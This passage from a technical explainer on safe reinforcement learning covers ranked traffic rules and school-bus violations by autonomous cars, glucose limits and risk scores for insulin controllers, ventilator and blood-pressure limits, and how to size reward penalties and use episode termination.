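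The result depends on the order of the rules, and an order that looks reasonable can be wrong for a particular case. In the list of 12, staying in the lane is sixth, below making way for an ambulance, and keeping to the schedule is last. In the broken-down car example, applying that order strictly would favor waiting behind the car, because no delay could justify crossing the line. The three-rule example avoids this only because it ranks progress above lane-keeping.

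Since such a planner breaks rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues recommend that a human operator or an automatic check approve each rule-breaking maneuver. Without approval, the car should perform a fail-safe maneuver that at least avoids a collision.

Many newer driving systems have no separate component for such a ranking. Xie and colleagues point out that older systems passed route instructions, such as "turn left", through a rule-based planner, which checked them against traffic lights and pedestrians before acting. In an end-to-end model, a single neural network turns camera images into driving actions, and it must learn from examples when to delay or ignore an instruction. Xie and colleagues labeled each moment of their training data by whether the expert driver followed the instruction, followed it cautiously or overrode it, and trained their model to choose one of these options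 before acting. On 150 simulated routes with unsafe instructions, their model had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the best version of an earlier model. The labels improved the model's choices but, unlike a strict ranking, did not guarantee that it would obey the higher rule.

### Getting missing rules from drivers and language models

No traffic code states how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist or how early to slow down for a crowded crossing. Engineers can learn such rules from recorded driving. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on drone recordings of real traffic to give each change from one state to the next a score φ. The score is near zero for changes that human drivers often make and higher for unusual ones. The learned rule is that φ must not exceed 0.05, and a planner combines this rule with hand-written limits on speed, acceleration and distance.

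DRIVE's main result is a violation rate of 0.0 percent for a rule that the system had itself learned. The competing methods broke that rule at most 0.08 percent of the time, so that rate hardly separates good planners from bad ones. The hand-written limits were harder to meet. On recordings that DRIVE had not trained on, its violation rate was 3.3 to 4.7 percent for the limit labeled "collision", a minimum distance of 10 m to the vehicle in front, and 3.3 to 5.8 percent for the speed limit.

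Recordings also show what drivers do, which is not always legal. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit by 10 km/h, speeding gets a low φ. But crossing the center line around a broken-down car may get a high φ only because few drivers had to do it while the drone was filming.

Language models can start from the text of the law instead. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and colleagues that looks up the traffic rules for the current place and situation, then uses a language model to interpret them for the planner. In their example, the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the relevant law, and the model infers that the car should stop. This makes it easier to handle laws that differ between regions, but Manas and colleagues call the approach experimental.

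A translation can look right and still lose part of the law. Let a mean that a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, and let h mean that the car is standing still. Someone might translate "stop for the school bus" as

G(a → F h)

which means that whenever the bus is signaling, the car must stop at some point. A car that stops for one second and then drives past the children satisfies this formula. US state laws generally require drivers to remain stopped, which needs the operator U, "until":

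G((a ∧ h) → (h U ¬a))

Once the car has stopped for a signaling bus, it must stand still until the bus stops signaling. Together the two formulas express the law.

### School buses and wrong lanes on public roads

Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the "until" part of that rule. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a school bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA, the car passed the crossing arm near the students, turned left across the front of the bus and then passed the stop arm on the other side.

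In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a conflict between staying stopped for a signaling school bus and not holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on. The corrected software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a signaling bus.

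The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but according to the report, the problem appeared only after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as blocking someone. An error in the order of two rules can therefore remain harmless for a long time, until a change elsewhere makes both rules apply at once. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

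The update did not end the violations. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. According to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The ranking of the rules made no difference here, because the car had received the wrong value for a in the formula.

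In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation of whether a recall has fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) says that most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations by late 2025 and asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's overall record, telling Axios that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure and the violations can both be accurate, because a car can break the law near a bus many times without hitting anyone.

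Tesla's cars have broken the rule that began this section. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles with the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving, after reports that it had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes, in some cases during or just after a turn. A human driver has to supervise this system, so its errors affect traffic only if the driver fails to correct them in time. In October 2026, the agency also began to review a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records the allegation that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones and lists no crashes. NHTSA has yet to decide whether the petition justifies an investigation. The school-zone rule also depends on time, since the lower limit applies only when the zone is active, either at certain hours or while a sign is flashing.

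Neither company publishes how its software represents traffic rules or what role reinforcement learning plays in it. These cases therefore show that obeying traffic law reliably is hard, even for companies with large engineering teams and millions of miles of experience, but they are not evidence that a particular training method failed.

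## Writing safe ranges for blood glucose and other vital signs

Limits on blood glucose are much easier to write than traffic rules, since a program can check the usual range of 70 to 180 mg/dL with two comparisons. Keeping glucose within that range is harder because an insulin pump can only lower it, and does so slowly, while meals raise it. How strongly a particular patient will respond to a dose is also not known in advance.

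### How automated insulin delivery works

Insulin is the hormone that allows cells to take up glucose from the blood. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost none, because their immune system has attacked the cells that make it. In type 2 diabetes, which accounts for 90 to 95 percent of cases, the body responds too weakly to insulin and does not make enough to compensate (Kovatchev, *Diabetes Technology*, 2012).

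An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor that measures glucose under the skin about every five minutes, a controller that calculates an insulin dose from recent readings, and a pump that delivers the dose under the skin. The pump gives a steady background supply, called *basal* insulin, and larger single doses, called *boluses*, to cover meals or correct high glucose. According to the interview study *What training and support do people need*, all commercial systems still need some input from the user, such as the amount of carbohydrate in a meal.

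Commercial controllers mainly use two conventional methods, which Basu, Kondrup and colleagues describe in *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller adjusts the insulin dose based on the gap between measured glucose and a target. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the body to predict glucose over the next few hours and chooses doses based on those predictions. In a reinforcement learning system, a trained policy would choose the dose instead.

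### The clinical thresholds

Doctors use four main thresholds for blood glucose. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) explains the lower two. At about 70 mg/dL, a person without diabetes begins to release adrenaline and similar hormones to counter the fall in glucose. Below 54 mg/dL, the brain starts to run short of glucose, and the patient needs immediate treatment. The upper two thresholds are 180 mg/dL, where hyperglycemia begins, and 250 mg/dL, where its more serious level begins.

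The American Diabetes Association defines severe hypoglycemia as an episode in which the patient needs another person's help to recover, whatever their glucose reading. Some patients need help at 55 mg/dL, while others notice no symptoms at 50, so a glucose threshold is only a proxy for the event doctors most want to prevent.

The range from 70 to 180 mg/dL goes back to the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large American study that reported its results in 1993. International experts made it the standard range for sensor data in 2017 and added goals for the share of time spent in it two years later, as the review *Time in range* recounts. The goals depend on the patient:

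| Patients | Target range (mg/dL) | Time in range | Time below range | Time above range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults | 70–180 | over 70% | under 4% | under 25% |
| Older or frail adults | 70–180 | over 50% | under 1% | under 50% |
| Pregnant women with type 1 diabetes | 63–140 | over 70% | under 4% | under 25% |

Most adults should also spend less than 1 percent of the time below 54 mg/dL and less than 5 percent above 250. A reading of 150 mg/dL is a violation in pregnancy but well within range for everyone else. The Japanese *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* also applies the pregnancy range to women with type 2 or gestational diabetes, although there is less evidence for these groups.

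Doctors accept more high glucose in older patients in exchange for fewer lows, which can cause falls and are harder for these patients to recognize. How much more is disputed. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* compares guidelines for frail patients, which use HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. The American Geriatrics Society suggests a value below 8 percent, while the US Department of Veterans Affairs recommends 8 to 9 percent. By the diabetes association's conversion table, 8 to 9 percent corresponds to an average of about 183 to 212 mg/dL, which is above the usual upper limit.

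All of these goals are soft limits with a budget. Doctors judge them over about two weeks of sensor data, so the 4 percent allowed for low glucose comes to about 13 hours. Fourteen lows of 55 minutes each would meet the goal, but so would a single 13-hour low, which could be fatal. A controller that works to the same goals therefore also needs a limit on how deep or how long any one episode may be.

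### Why "never above 180" can be impossible

Insulin that a pump delivers under the skin takes time to reach the blood. Kovatchev notes that glucose can therefore rise after a meal even if the patient takes the right dose on time.

A hypothetical patient at 120 mg/dL eats a meal that would raise glucose by 160 mg/dL without insulin, including 100 mg/dL in the first 45 minutes. Each unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL in total, but only 4 mg/dL of that drop comes in the first 45 minutes. Four units offset the whole meal (4 × 40 = 160). Even if the pump delivers them at the first bite, glucose climbs to 120 + 100 − 16 = 204 mg/dL before it returns to 120.

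To hold the peak at 180 mg/dL, the pump would have to deliver ten units of insulin. That dose would lower glucose by a total of 400 mg/dL, while the meal would raise it by only 160, so the overdose would be life-threatening. In this example, every policy that keeps glucose within the upper limit later pushes it below the lower limit. Taking the insulin 15 or 20 minutes before the meal reduces the peak, but the user then has to know when the food will arrive and be sure to eat it.

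The diabetes association does list a peak below 180 mg/dL after meals as a goal for many adults. It also allows them up to a quarter of the day above that level, so it evidently does not mean the goal as a hard limit. An engineer could write the rule in the temporal logic of the previous section. With g for glucose in mg/dL,

G(g > 180 → F[0,3h] g ≤ 180)

means that whenever glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL, it must come back down within three hours. Three hours is a judgment call, and it suits some meals better than others. Fat and protein can delay and prolong the rise in ways that a carbohydrate count misses, as the review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* points out. Kovatchev's example is pizza. A dose that matches its carbohydrates may act too early, so that glucose is low soon after the meal and high for hours afterwards.

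### Lows harm quickly, highs mostly slowly

Low glucose can lead to confusion, seizures, coma and death, sometimes within an hour or two, and a confused driver can injure other people. High glucose mostly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. In the 1993 trial, patients on intensive treatment had an average HbA1c of about 7 percent, compared with 9 percent on standard treatment, and their rates of developing or worsening damage were 50 to 76 percent lower. However, *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data* (Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues, 2000) reports that intensive treatment was associated with at least three times as many episodes of severe hypoglycemia.

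A controller could avoid nearly all low glucose caused by the pump by withholding insulin. Withholding it for an hour or two is often the right response to falling glucose. But without any insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop *ketoacidosis* within a day. The body burns fat instead of glucose, and acids build up in the blood until the patient needs emergency treatment. An insulin pump therefore cannot stay off for long, unlike a factory robot, which can respond to most faults by stopping.

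### Delayed insulin and stacked doses

An insulin dose takes hours to act, so a controller that uses only the current glucose reading will keep adding insulin as if the earlier doses had not worked, a problem called *insulin stacking*.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 240 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL in total. The correct dose is (240 − 120)/40 = 3 units. An hour later, a quarter of the dose has acted, and glucose has fallen to 210 mg/dL. A controller that applies the same formula again gives (210 − 120)/40 = 2.25 more units. Each dose looked reasonable given the reading at the time, but together they lower glucose by 5.25 × 40 = 210 mg/dL, which would take the patient to 30 mg/dL, deep in the dangerous range.

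The usual remedy is to keep track of *insulin on board*, the insulin that the patient has received but that has yet to act. After the first hour, this was three quarters of 3 units, or 2.25 units, which was exactly enough to bring glucose from 210 to 120. No further dose was necessary. As a constraint, the rule is

g − S·I ≥ 70

where S is the fall in glucose per unit of insulin (the patient's *insulin sensitivity*) and I is the insulin on board. After the second dose, I is 4.5 units and the left side is 210 − 180 = 30, so the constraint would have blocked that dose. The formula identifies many of the doomed states that a check of glucose alone would miss. It also leaves out food that the patient has not yet absorbed, which makes it too strict just after a meal. The controller of Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for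 Blood Glucose Regulation*, includes a cap on insulin on board among its fixed rules.

No device measures S or I. The controller knows how much insulin the pump delivered and estimates I from a standard curve, but both absorption and S vary. If one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of the assumed 40, the first correction of 3 units alone brings glucose from 240 to 60 mg/dL. An engineer can plan for the most sensitive patient by limiting the correction to 2 units, but a patient with the usual sensitivity then stays at 160 mg/dL.

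Insulin sensitivity also changes within the same person, and exercise raises it. To account for this, users of the Omnipod 5, a commercial insulin-delivery system, can select an activity setting that reduces insulin delivery and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL, according to an FDA summary republished by Innolitics, a medical-software company. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) contrast differences in insulin sensitivity with those in robotics, where training and use often differ in observable quantities such as size.

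### What the sensor misses

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, not in the blood. Most studies that Kovatchev reviewed found that glucose in this fluid lagged behind blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes, though the relationship is more complicated than a fixed delay. If the lag is 10 minutes and glucose is falling at 2 mg/dL per minute, blood glucose is already at 60 mg/dL when the sensor reads 80.

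The limit in the software therefore has to be stricter than the clinical one. Kwon and colleagues use 80 mg/dL instead of 70 when they check predicted glucose, to allow for prediction errors. With the lag and rate of fall above, a limit on the raw reading would have to be 90 mg/dL. But if glucose is steady at 85, that limit would stop the insulin unnecessarily, much as an enlarged collision shape rules out harmless robot poses. A limit that depends on both the reading and its rate of change avoids some of these unnecessary stops, but it is more sensitive to sensor noise.

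### A risk score instead of a threshold

A count of violations treats 69 mg/dL and 40 mg/dL alike. Many researchers use a continuous score instead, the best known of which is the risk function that Kovatchev and colleagues derived in 2000. In mg/dL it is

f(g) = 1.509[(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381]

and the risk is 10f². For 50 mg/dL, ln g is about 3.912, which becomes 4.387 when raised to the power 1.084. Subtracting 5.381 gives −0.994, and multiplying by 1.509 gives f = −1.50, so the risk is 10 × 2.25 = 22.5. Other values are:

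| Glucose (mg/dL) | 40 | 50 | 54 | 70 | 112.5 | 180 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 36.4 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 22.4 |

The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, where a few mg/dL matter a great deal, and compresses the high end. A fall from 70 to 60 mg/dL adds 5.8 to the risk, while a rise from 180 to 190 adds 1.9. The function is convenient for reinforcement learning because the learner receives a stronger signal the further glucose drifts from 112.5 mg/dL.

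By this score, 50 and 250 mg/dL are equally risky. This follows from how Kovatchev and colleagues designed the scale, not from a measurement. They required both the full range of a glucose meter, 20 to 600 mg/dL, and the target range, 70 to 180, to be symmetric around zero on the scale, so that f(600) = −f(20) and f(180) = −f(70). They then scaled the result so that the risk runs from 0 to 100. Those three conditions determine the three constants in the formula. The equal risk at 70 and 180 is therefore an assumption, although a 2017 conference report, *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose*, describes it as something the researchers "determined".

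Kovatchev and colleagues tested the score on 96 adults with type 1 diabetes. They averaged the risk of each person's readings separately for the low and high sides. The low-side average was 5.2 in patients with repeated severe hypoglycemia in the past year and 2.0 in those with none. The low-side average, the history of severe hypoglycemia and the speed at which the risk changed together accounted for 46 percent of the variation in severe episodes over the following six months. The high-side average correlated with HbA1c at 0.7. This is good evidence that each half of the curve tracks its own kind of harm. But it doesn't establish how much risk on the high side equals a given risk on the low side, which a learner needs in order to trade one against the other.

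Changing the assumed target range changes how much weight the risk function gives to high glucose relative to low glucose. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management*, a study of low glucose after weight-loss surgery, derived new constants for a target range of 70 to 140 mg/dL and a sensor that reads from 40 to 500 mg/dL. With these constants, the risk at 180 mg/dL is about 20 instead of 8, while the risk at 70 mg/dL hardly changes.

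Another risk score in use is the Magni function, whose formula appears in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, a study of deep reinforcement learning. The function has its minimum near 139 mg/dL and assigns 70 mg/dL about seven times the risk of 180 mg/dL. A policy trained on it should keep glucose higher than one trained on Kovatchev's function, even with the same simulator and learning algorithm.

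None of these scores accounts for how soon harm may follow. An hour at 50 mg/dL adds as much to Kovatchev's average as an hour at 250, although an hour at 50 may end in a seizure and an hour at 250 can follow an ordinary large meal. The clinical goals are stricter about low glucose, allowing up to 5 percent of the time above 250 mg/dL but only 1 percent below 54. Kwon and colleagues penalize low glucose more heavily in the risk term of their reward because it is more dangerous in the short term.

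### What the US regulator requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies software that calculates insulin doses and commands a separate pump as an "interoperable automated glycemic controller". It created the category in December 2019 for Control-IQ, Tandem Diabetes Care's controller, and published the rule as *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Other manufacturers can use a faster approval route if their product is substantially equivalent to one already in the category. The agency cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm under the rule in December 2025 (FDA clearance letter, 2025) and a Medtronic algorithm for predicted low glucose in February 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

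The rule requires manufacturers to provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic situations, and FDA decides whether the controller's performance is appropriate. It contains no glucose threshold, such as a requirement to keep patients above 70 mg/dL, and doesn't require proof that the controller will never cause a severe low. The labeling must report how often severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the study, and warn against use in children except where data show that the controller is safe for them.

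Many of the requirements concern failures outside the dosing calculation. The controller may use only sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative. It must operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. It must also record its commands, the pump's confirmations, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The manufacturer must trace every identified hazard to a measure that controls it and show that the measure works in the final design.

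Treatment must remain safe when the controller loses contact with a device. If the Omnipod 5 goes 20 minutes without a glucose reading, it delivers no more than the preset basal insulin until readings return. This is a sensible compromise between stopping insulin altogether and continuing to adjust doses without glucose data, though even basal insulin can cause low blood glucose if the patient has skipped a meal or exercised.

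The rule does not mention machine learning and applies to a trained policy as it does to any other controller. It requires a way to update the software without making it unsafe. A policy that kept learning from each patient after sale would be harder to reconcile with the rule, because the clinical data cover only the version used in the trial.

### Ventilators and blood-pressure drugs

In intensive care, engineers often lack the single main variable and fairly settled thresholds that they have in glucose control. A mechanical ventilator, for example, pushes air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe adequately, and its settings affect several quantities that each have a limit. Large breaths injure the lungs. In an American trial from 2000 on patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, 31 percent of those given small breaths (6 mL per kilogram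 of the weight predicted from their height) died, compared with 40 percent of those given large ones. The trial's protocol also set limits on lung pressure, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood acidity.

These limits can conflict. For example, a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg might receive 20 breaths a minute of 420 mL each. About 150 mL of each breath stays in the airways and exchanges no gas, so 270 × 20 = 5,400 mL a minute reaches the parts of the lungs that do. If the pressure is too high, the ventilator can reduce each breath to 4 mL/kg, or 280 mL, but it must then deliver 5,400/130 ≈ 42 breaths a minute to remove the same amount of carbon dioxide. The protocol's maximum was 35. At that rate, only 4,550 mL a minute takes part in gas exchange, and carbon dioxide in the blood rises by nearly a fifth, which makes the blood more acidic. Separate safe ranges for each variable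 could therefore rule out every setting. The engineer has to specify which limit to relax first, as in the ranked traffic rules, and doctors tolerate some extra acidity to protect the lungs.

Norepinephrine, the most common drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock (a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection), acts and wears off within minutes, so its doses don't stack as insulin doses do. But blood pressure alone is a poor measure of safety. A patient who holds an average pressure of 65 mmHg on a small dose is much better off than one who needs ten times as much, because high doses can disturb the heart rhythm and severely reduce blood flow to the fingers and gut. The unsafe set should therefore depend on dose as well as pressure, and preferably also on signs of blood flow such as urine output.

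Doctors commonly start with a target mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, but they disagree about which patients need a higher or lower one. SEPSISPAM, a 2014 French trial, compared a target of 80 to 85 mmHg with one of 65 to 70 mmHg and found no significant difference in deaths. But among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, fewer needed dialysis at the higher target. In the British 65 Trial of 2020, doctors let pressure fall to between 60 and 65 mmHg in one group of patients aged 65 and over. Of these patients, 41 percent died within 90 days, compared with 44 percent under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. A controller with a fixed floor of 65 mmHg would have given many patients in the lower-pressure group more vasopressor, with no clear benefit.

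## Penalizing unsafe states and ending the episode

An engineer who has specified an unsafe set can add one line of code that subtracts a penalty P from the reward whenever the system enters the set. The learning algorithm stays the same, but P is hard to choose.

### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a shortcut through the oncoming lane gains a car 10 points but carries a 1 percent risk of a crash, which has a penalty of P points. The shortcut is worth 10 − 0.01P points on average, so the best policy takes it unless P exceeds 1,000. To be safe, an engineer might set P to 1,000,000. But ordinary driving carries some risk too. If a normal trip earns 50 points with a 0.01 percent risk of a crash, it now averages 50 − 100 = −50 points, so the best policy is to stay parked and earn zero.

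Any P between 1,000 and 500,000 works here, but a workable range doesn't always exist. If the shortcut's crash risk were only 0.001 percent, P would have to exceed 1,000,000 to rule it out, and at that level the car stays parked. The shortcut would then earn more points per unit of crash risk than driving does, so no crash penalty could rule out the shortcut and still let the car drive. An engineer who wants to forbid the shortcut because it is illegal has to penalize the lane crossing itself. The car then incurs the penalty every time it takes the shortcut, so any penalty above 10 points is enough, provided that the rule exempts lawful crossings.

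Penalties for rare events are also hard to learn from. With P at 100,000, crashes lower the average score of a normal trip by 10 points, but the learner goes thousands of trips without a penalty and then loses 100,000 points on one. Even after 10,000 trips, its estimate of the average is typically off by about 10 points, which is as much as the shortcut is worth.

A fixed penalty also leads to all-or-nothing behavior. The best policy always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 1,000 points and never takes it if the penalty is above 1,000. At exactly 1,000, every mixture of taking and avoiding the shortcut is equally good. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) concludes that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that permit a small amount of risk. Such tasks call for an explicit risk budget and an algorithm that adjusts the weight on violations during training,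 as the next section explains.

### Penalties that are provably large enough

Thomas and colleagues derived a sufficient penalty for systems without randomness. In their setup, a learner that enters the unsafe set stays there and loses C points at every later step. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and every doomed state leads to a violation within H steps. The best policy then never takes an action that leads to an unsafe or doomed state, provided that

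C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. The best unsafe outcome is H steps at the maximum reward followed by the penalty C at every step forever, and the worst safe outcome is the minimum reward forever. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 points at the violation. After discounting, a 10.6-point penalty ten steps from now cancels out the 9.6 points gained from ten steps at full reward.

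The required penalty grows exponentially with H because discounting shrinks penalties that come later. The single penalty rises to 173 points for H = 100 and about 15,100 for H = 500. H counts decisions, so a pump that doses every five minutes, using insulin that acts over four hours, has H = 48 and requires a penalty of 62.

Massiani and colleagues prove more generally that a finite penalty is always enough if the system has no randomness and doomed states fail within a bounded time. They also show that the penalty required depends on the rest of the reward. In one example, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for holding the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When the reward was 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111, because the satellite could still collect reward after failure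 had become certain. With a reward that decreased with speed and fuel use, the penalty had to be about 136. They advise penalizing the earliest state from which failure is certain. Barrier functions, which a later section covers, can also provide early warning.

These guarantees assume that the system can stay safe forever from any safe state, which is rarely true on a road with other drivers. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random systems, in which an action counts as safe if a good policy can keep the later risk of a violation below p. Every other action must lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula yields a usable penalty only if qγ^H is larger than p. With p = 1 percent, H = 10 and the same rewards as before, the single penalty is about 124 points if q is 50 percent, but over 12,000 if q is 2 percent. In traffic, the risks of safe and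 unsafe actions are seldom clearly separated, so the second case is closer to driving. Where failure cannot be ruled out, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task, as in the example of the parked car.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest sufficient penalty when outcomes may be random and the learner does not discount. Their answer is

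(R_max − R_min) × D/K

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to end an episode. K, which they call controllability, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. If each step costs between 0 and 1 point and D is 100 steps, the penalty is 100 when K = 1 and 1,000 when K = 0.1. The theory considers only policies that eventually end the episode, which excludes staying parked forever. It also treats all violations as equally bad.

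An engineer seldom knows D or K, so the algorithm estimates the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values that the learner has predicted so far. In a test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. An ordinary learner with a penalty of 1 and two methods with a violation budget of zero all still collided fairly often. The estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, but the robot also earned less reward.

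The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues instead calculates C from the rewards seen so far and lets the learner practice ten steps ahead in a learned model, so it can encounter many of the penalties in the model's predictions before it acts. On four simulated robots, it earned rewards similar to or better than those of methods without such a model, with far fewer violations. The proof requires planning for the worst case among the model's predictions, but the tested version used their average because the worst case made the learner too cautious. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning.

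The choice of learning algorithm can also weaken a penalty. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions partly random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that with this bonus, no finite penalty rules out unsafe actions completely, although a penalty above some threshold makes the policy's most likely action safe. A large enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty. In a test with a one-legged hopping robot and a penalty of 500, some policies trained with a large bonus learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

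Researchers still often choose penalties by trial and error. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two learners for comparison, one penalized 1 per violation and the other 1,000. Both learners for the quadrotor started from a policy that could already follow its path, because they might otherwise have explored poorly.

### Ending the episode

Many training simulations end the episode when a violation occurs. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a study of four-legged robots, ends it whenever any part of the robot except a foot touches the ground. Termination acts as a penalty because the learner loses all later rewards, so the engineer doesn't have to choose P. At 1 point per step and γ = 0.99, that loss can be as large as 100 points.

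When a crash ends the episode, the agent loses only the reward it could still have earned. If a car earns 1 point for each percent of its route, it loses 90 points by crashing after 10 percent but only 2 by crashing after 98 percent. Termination alone therefore does little to discourage crashes near the destination.

Ending the episode at a violation encourages violations if the remaining rewards are negative. Engineers often subtract 1 point per step so that the learner finishes quickly. A car with 100 steps left then loses 100 points by driving on. If a crash subtracts 50 points and ends the episode, crashing gives the car a higher total reward. Discounting at 0.99 does not change this, because the car still loses about 63 points over the remaining steps.

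Glucose control has the same problem if the reward is the negative of Kovatchev's risk score and the simulation stops when glucose becomes dangerously low. The learner loses about 2,240 points if a patient stays at 250 mg/dL for 100 five-minute steps. If the penalty for stopping is 1,000 points, a fatal overdose of insulin scores better than leaving glucose high.

One remedy is to make the penalty for a violation larger than any loss the learner could avoid by ending early. Another is to add a constant to every reward so that none is negative, but the learner may then prolong the episode. For example, a car that earns 1 point per step until it arrives earns the most by arriving as late as possible. Rewarding progress along the route avoids both problems.

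The software also has to distinguish episodes that end in a violation from those that reach the time limit. *Learning to Walk With Less* records time-outs separately, since a robot that walks well until time runs out has not failed. Ending an episode early can also distort safety measurements. A robot that falls after ten steps may appear safer than one that walks for a thousand, because it has had little time to break any other limit. *LOCU* (2026), a study of methods for handling several constraints, therefore keeps the episode running after a fall and holds the robot's state and reward fixed until the scheduled end.

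### Constraints as Terminations

Real robots have many limits, and an untrained robot breaks some of them at almost every step. If every violation ends the episode, the robot may never get far enough to learn anything. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) solves this by making termination partial. At each step, it calculates a termination probability δ from the size of the violation and multiplies the current and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulation continues, so the robot can learn to recover.

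For each limit, the method divides the violation by the largest recent violation of that limit, then multiplies the result by a maximum that the engineer sets. This gives a value δ for each limit, and the method uses the highest. Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit of 3 N·m by 0.6 N·m, the largest recent excess is 1.2 N·m and the maximum is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125, and the learner keeps 87.5 percent of its current and future reward. Ten such steps in a row would leave it with 26 percent.

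Chane-Sane and colleagues trained the small four-legged robot Solo-12 in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms. They set the maximum termination probability to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot forces, so a large violation could remove all later reward. For the other limits, they raised the maximum from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which left the robot room to explore early on.

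On flat simulated ground, the method exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for an earlier constrained method, and earned about 15 percent more reward. Ordinary termination at any violation earned no reward, and neither did a version with the maximum set to 1 for every limit.

On the real robot, the trained policies crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body in 79 percent of attempts. They again exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time (about 0.3 seconds per minute), which is good for a soft limit but not enough for a hard limit that must never be exceeded. The robot also often would not climb stairs sideways, and succeeded in only 42.5 percent of those attempts. When the researchers made following the speed command a constraint too, success on the sideways stairs rose to 85 percent, but the average share of time above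 the torque limit increased to 1.7 percent.

Later work has extended the method to other robots and found a problem when the reward includes penalties. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out that multiplying the reward by 1 − δ also shrinks any penalty it contains. If the penalty for jerky movement is 5 points and δ is 0.8, the penalty falls to 1 point just when the robot is breaking a limit, and at δ = 1 it disappears. They rewrote each penalty as a reward for good behavior that never falls below zero. In a simulation of a four-legged robot with an arm on the Moon, a policy trained this way broke no hard limits and spent as little as a tenth of the time beyond its soft limits that a policy trained without constraints did.

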